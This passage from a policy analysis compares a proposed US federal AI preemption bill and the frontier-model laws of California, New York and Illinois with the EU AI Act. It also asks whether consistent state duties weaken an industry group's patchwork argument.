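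Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would override state laws and create a national regulatory framework, which makes it closer to Luna's proposal than the moratorium was. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues that preemption will require this kind of bipartisan compromise. Democrats are likely to want stronger federal duties in return for their votes, so a law that gave AAF's analysts the uniformity they want might also impose more regulation than they would like.

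### State laws that resemble the AI Act

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed laws for developers of the most capable models. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. New York combines incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois added audits in a law signed on 6 July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three laws share enough definitions and core duties to form a coherent system. It concludes that they are moving American regulation toward something comparable to the AI Act.

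That comparison is closest for the Act's duties on models with systemic risk, which also include risk assessment and incident reporting. It is weaker for the rest of the Act because the three laws do not sort every use of AI into tiers. California's law covers fewer models than the EU's duties because its threshold is 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the EU's.

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, saw a different resemblance to the Act in state proposals on algorithmic discrimination. These proposals deal with decisions such as hiring and are closer to the Act's high-risk tier. He warned that the country was well on its way to "imposing a version of EU AI policy."

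Neither resemblance proves that legislators copied Europe. Several leading developers had published safety frameworks before either the EU's Code of Practice or the state laws required them, so lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic may have drawn on the same company practices. American states have also long had their own discrimination laws.

The three frontier laws also complicate AAF's patchwork argument. If their duties are consistent, a developer can do much of the work once, and the main remaining objection is that the duties are too heavy. The chatbot laws better illustrate the confusion Luna describes. Complying in California, New York and Illinois should add fairly little cost for a large developer that already prepares risk assessments and incident reports for the European Commission. An American developer that stays out of Europe would have to start from scratch.
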